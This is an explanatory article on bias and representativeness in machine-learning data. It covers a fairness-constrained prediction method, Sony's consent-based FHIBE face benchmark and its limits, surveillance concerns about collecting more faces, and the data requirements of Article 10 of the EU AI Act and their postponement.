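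Thomas and colleagues blame the performance measure, because minimizing squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the overall average. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the problem is noise in the résumé score, so a less noisy score would also help. With a noise variance of 0.25, the best line would have a slope of 0.89 and the gap would be 0.22. A company that can't get better information can change the measure instead. Thomas and colleagues designed a method that accepts a rule only if the gap is small enough with a chosen probability. They tested it on the university grades of 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The new method kept the gap within 0.05 grade points with a probability of about 95%, but its predictions were somewhat less accurate.

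### Collecting faces with consent

Collecting more data is still necessary despite these failures. Chen and colleagues estimate that further sampling of the less represented sex could remove the whole gap between male and female authors in predictions of book ratings. But photographs of people are expensive to collect properly, and it is easier to copy them from the internet without asking the people in them, as IBM did.

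Sony's research division created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave their consent, were paid and can withdraw their images later. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. The images also have labels for features such as hairstyle, lighting and camera, which helped the researchers look for the causes of gaps in performance. Some systems did worse on people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers traced part of this to a greater variety of hairstyles. This fits earlier work by Albiero and colleagues on hair and face recognition.

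FHIBE is small because consent, payment and careful labelling cost far more per picture than copying from the web. It has about 24 people per country on average. A system that made no errors on 24 people could still have a true error rate of 12%, so testing on FHIBE can't show that a system works well in each country. Groups defined by several properties at once are even smaller. For this reason, a project to balance the people shown in ImageNet could balance only one property at a time, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report.

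Sony intends FHIBE for testing systems, not for training them. This makes the right to withdraw easier to respect, because Sony can delete a picture from a test set, but it is hard to remove the picture's influence from a network that has learned from it. It also means that developers can use FHIBE to detect a shortage in their training data, but not to fill it.

Some people object to gathering more faces even with consent. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can place a burden of surveillance on the groups it is meant to help. If police use the finished system, members of a minority may be asked to supply their faces so that cameras can recognise them more reliably. Better data would protect some of them from false matches but make all of them easier to track. Error rates aren't enough to judge whether that is a good exchange, and the people concerned may reasonably refuse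 it.

### "Sufficiently representative" data in European law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, policing and medicine. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom customers will use the system, and reflect the place and setting of use. Providers may combine datasets to meet these conditions.

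The article sets no quota, which is sensible because the best mix varies so much between tasks. A provider could defend a proportional sample, an equal one or something in between by showing that it suits the purpose. Combining datasets to cover more people is riskier than the article's wording suggests, since each new source can add a cue of the kind that Compton and colleagues found. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases and to state what they assume the data measure. Stating that assumption would be more useful than any rule about numbers for an algorithm that predicts cost in place of illness.

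Providers need to know people's ethnicity or health to check for gaps between groups, but European privacy law restricts the use of such information. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU AI Act allowed them to use it to detect and correct bias if other data was not sufficient, as long as they protected it and deleted it afterwards.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
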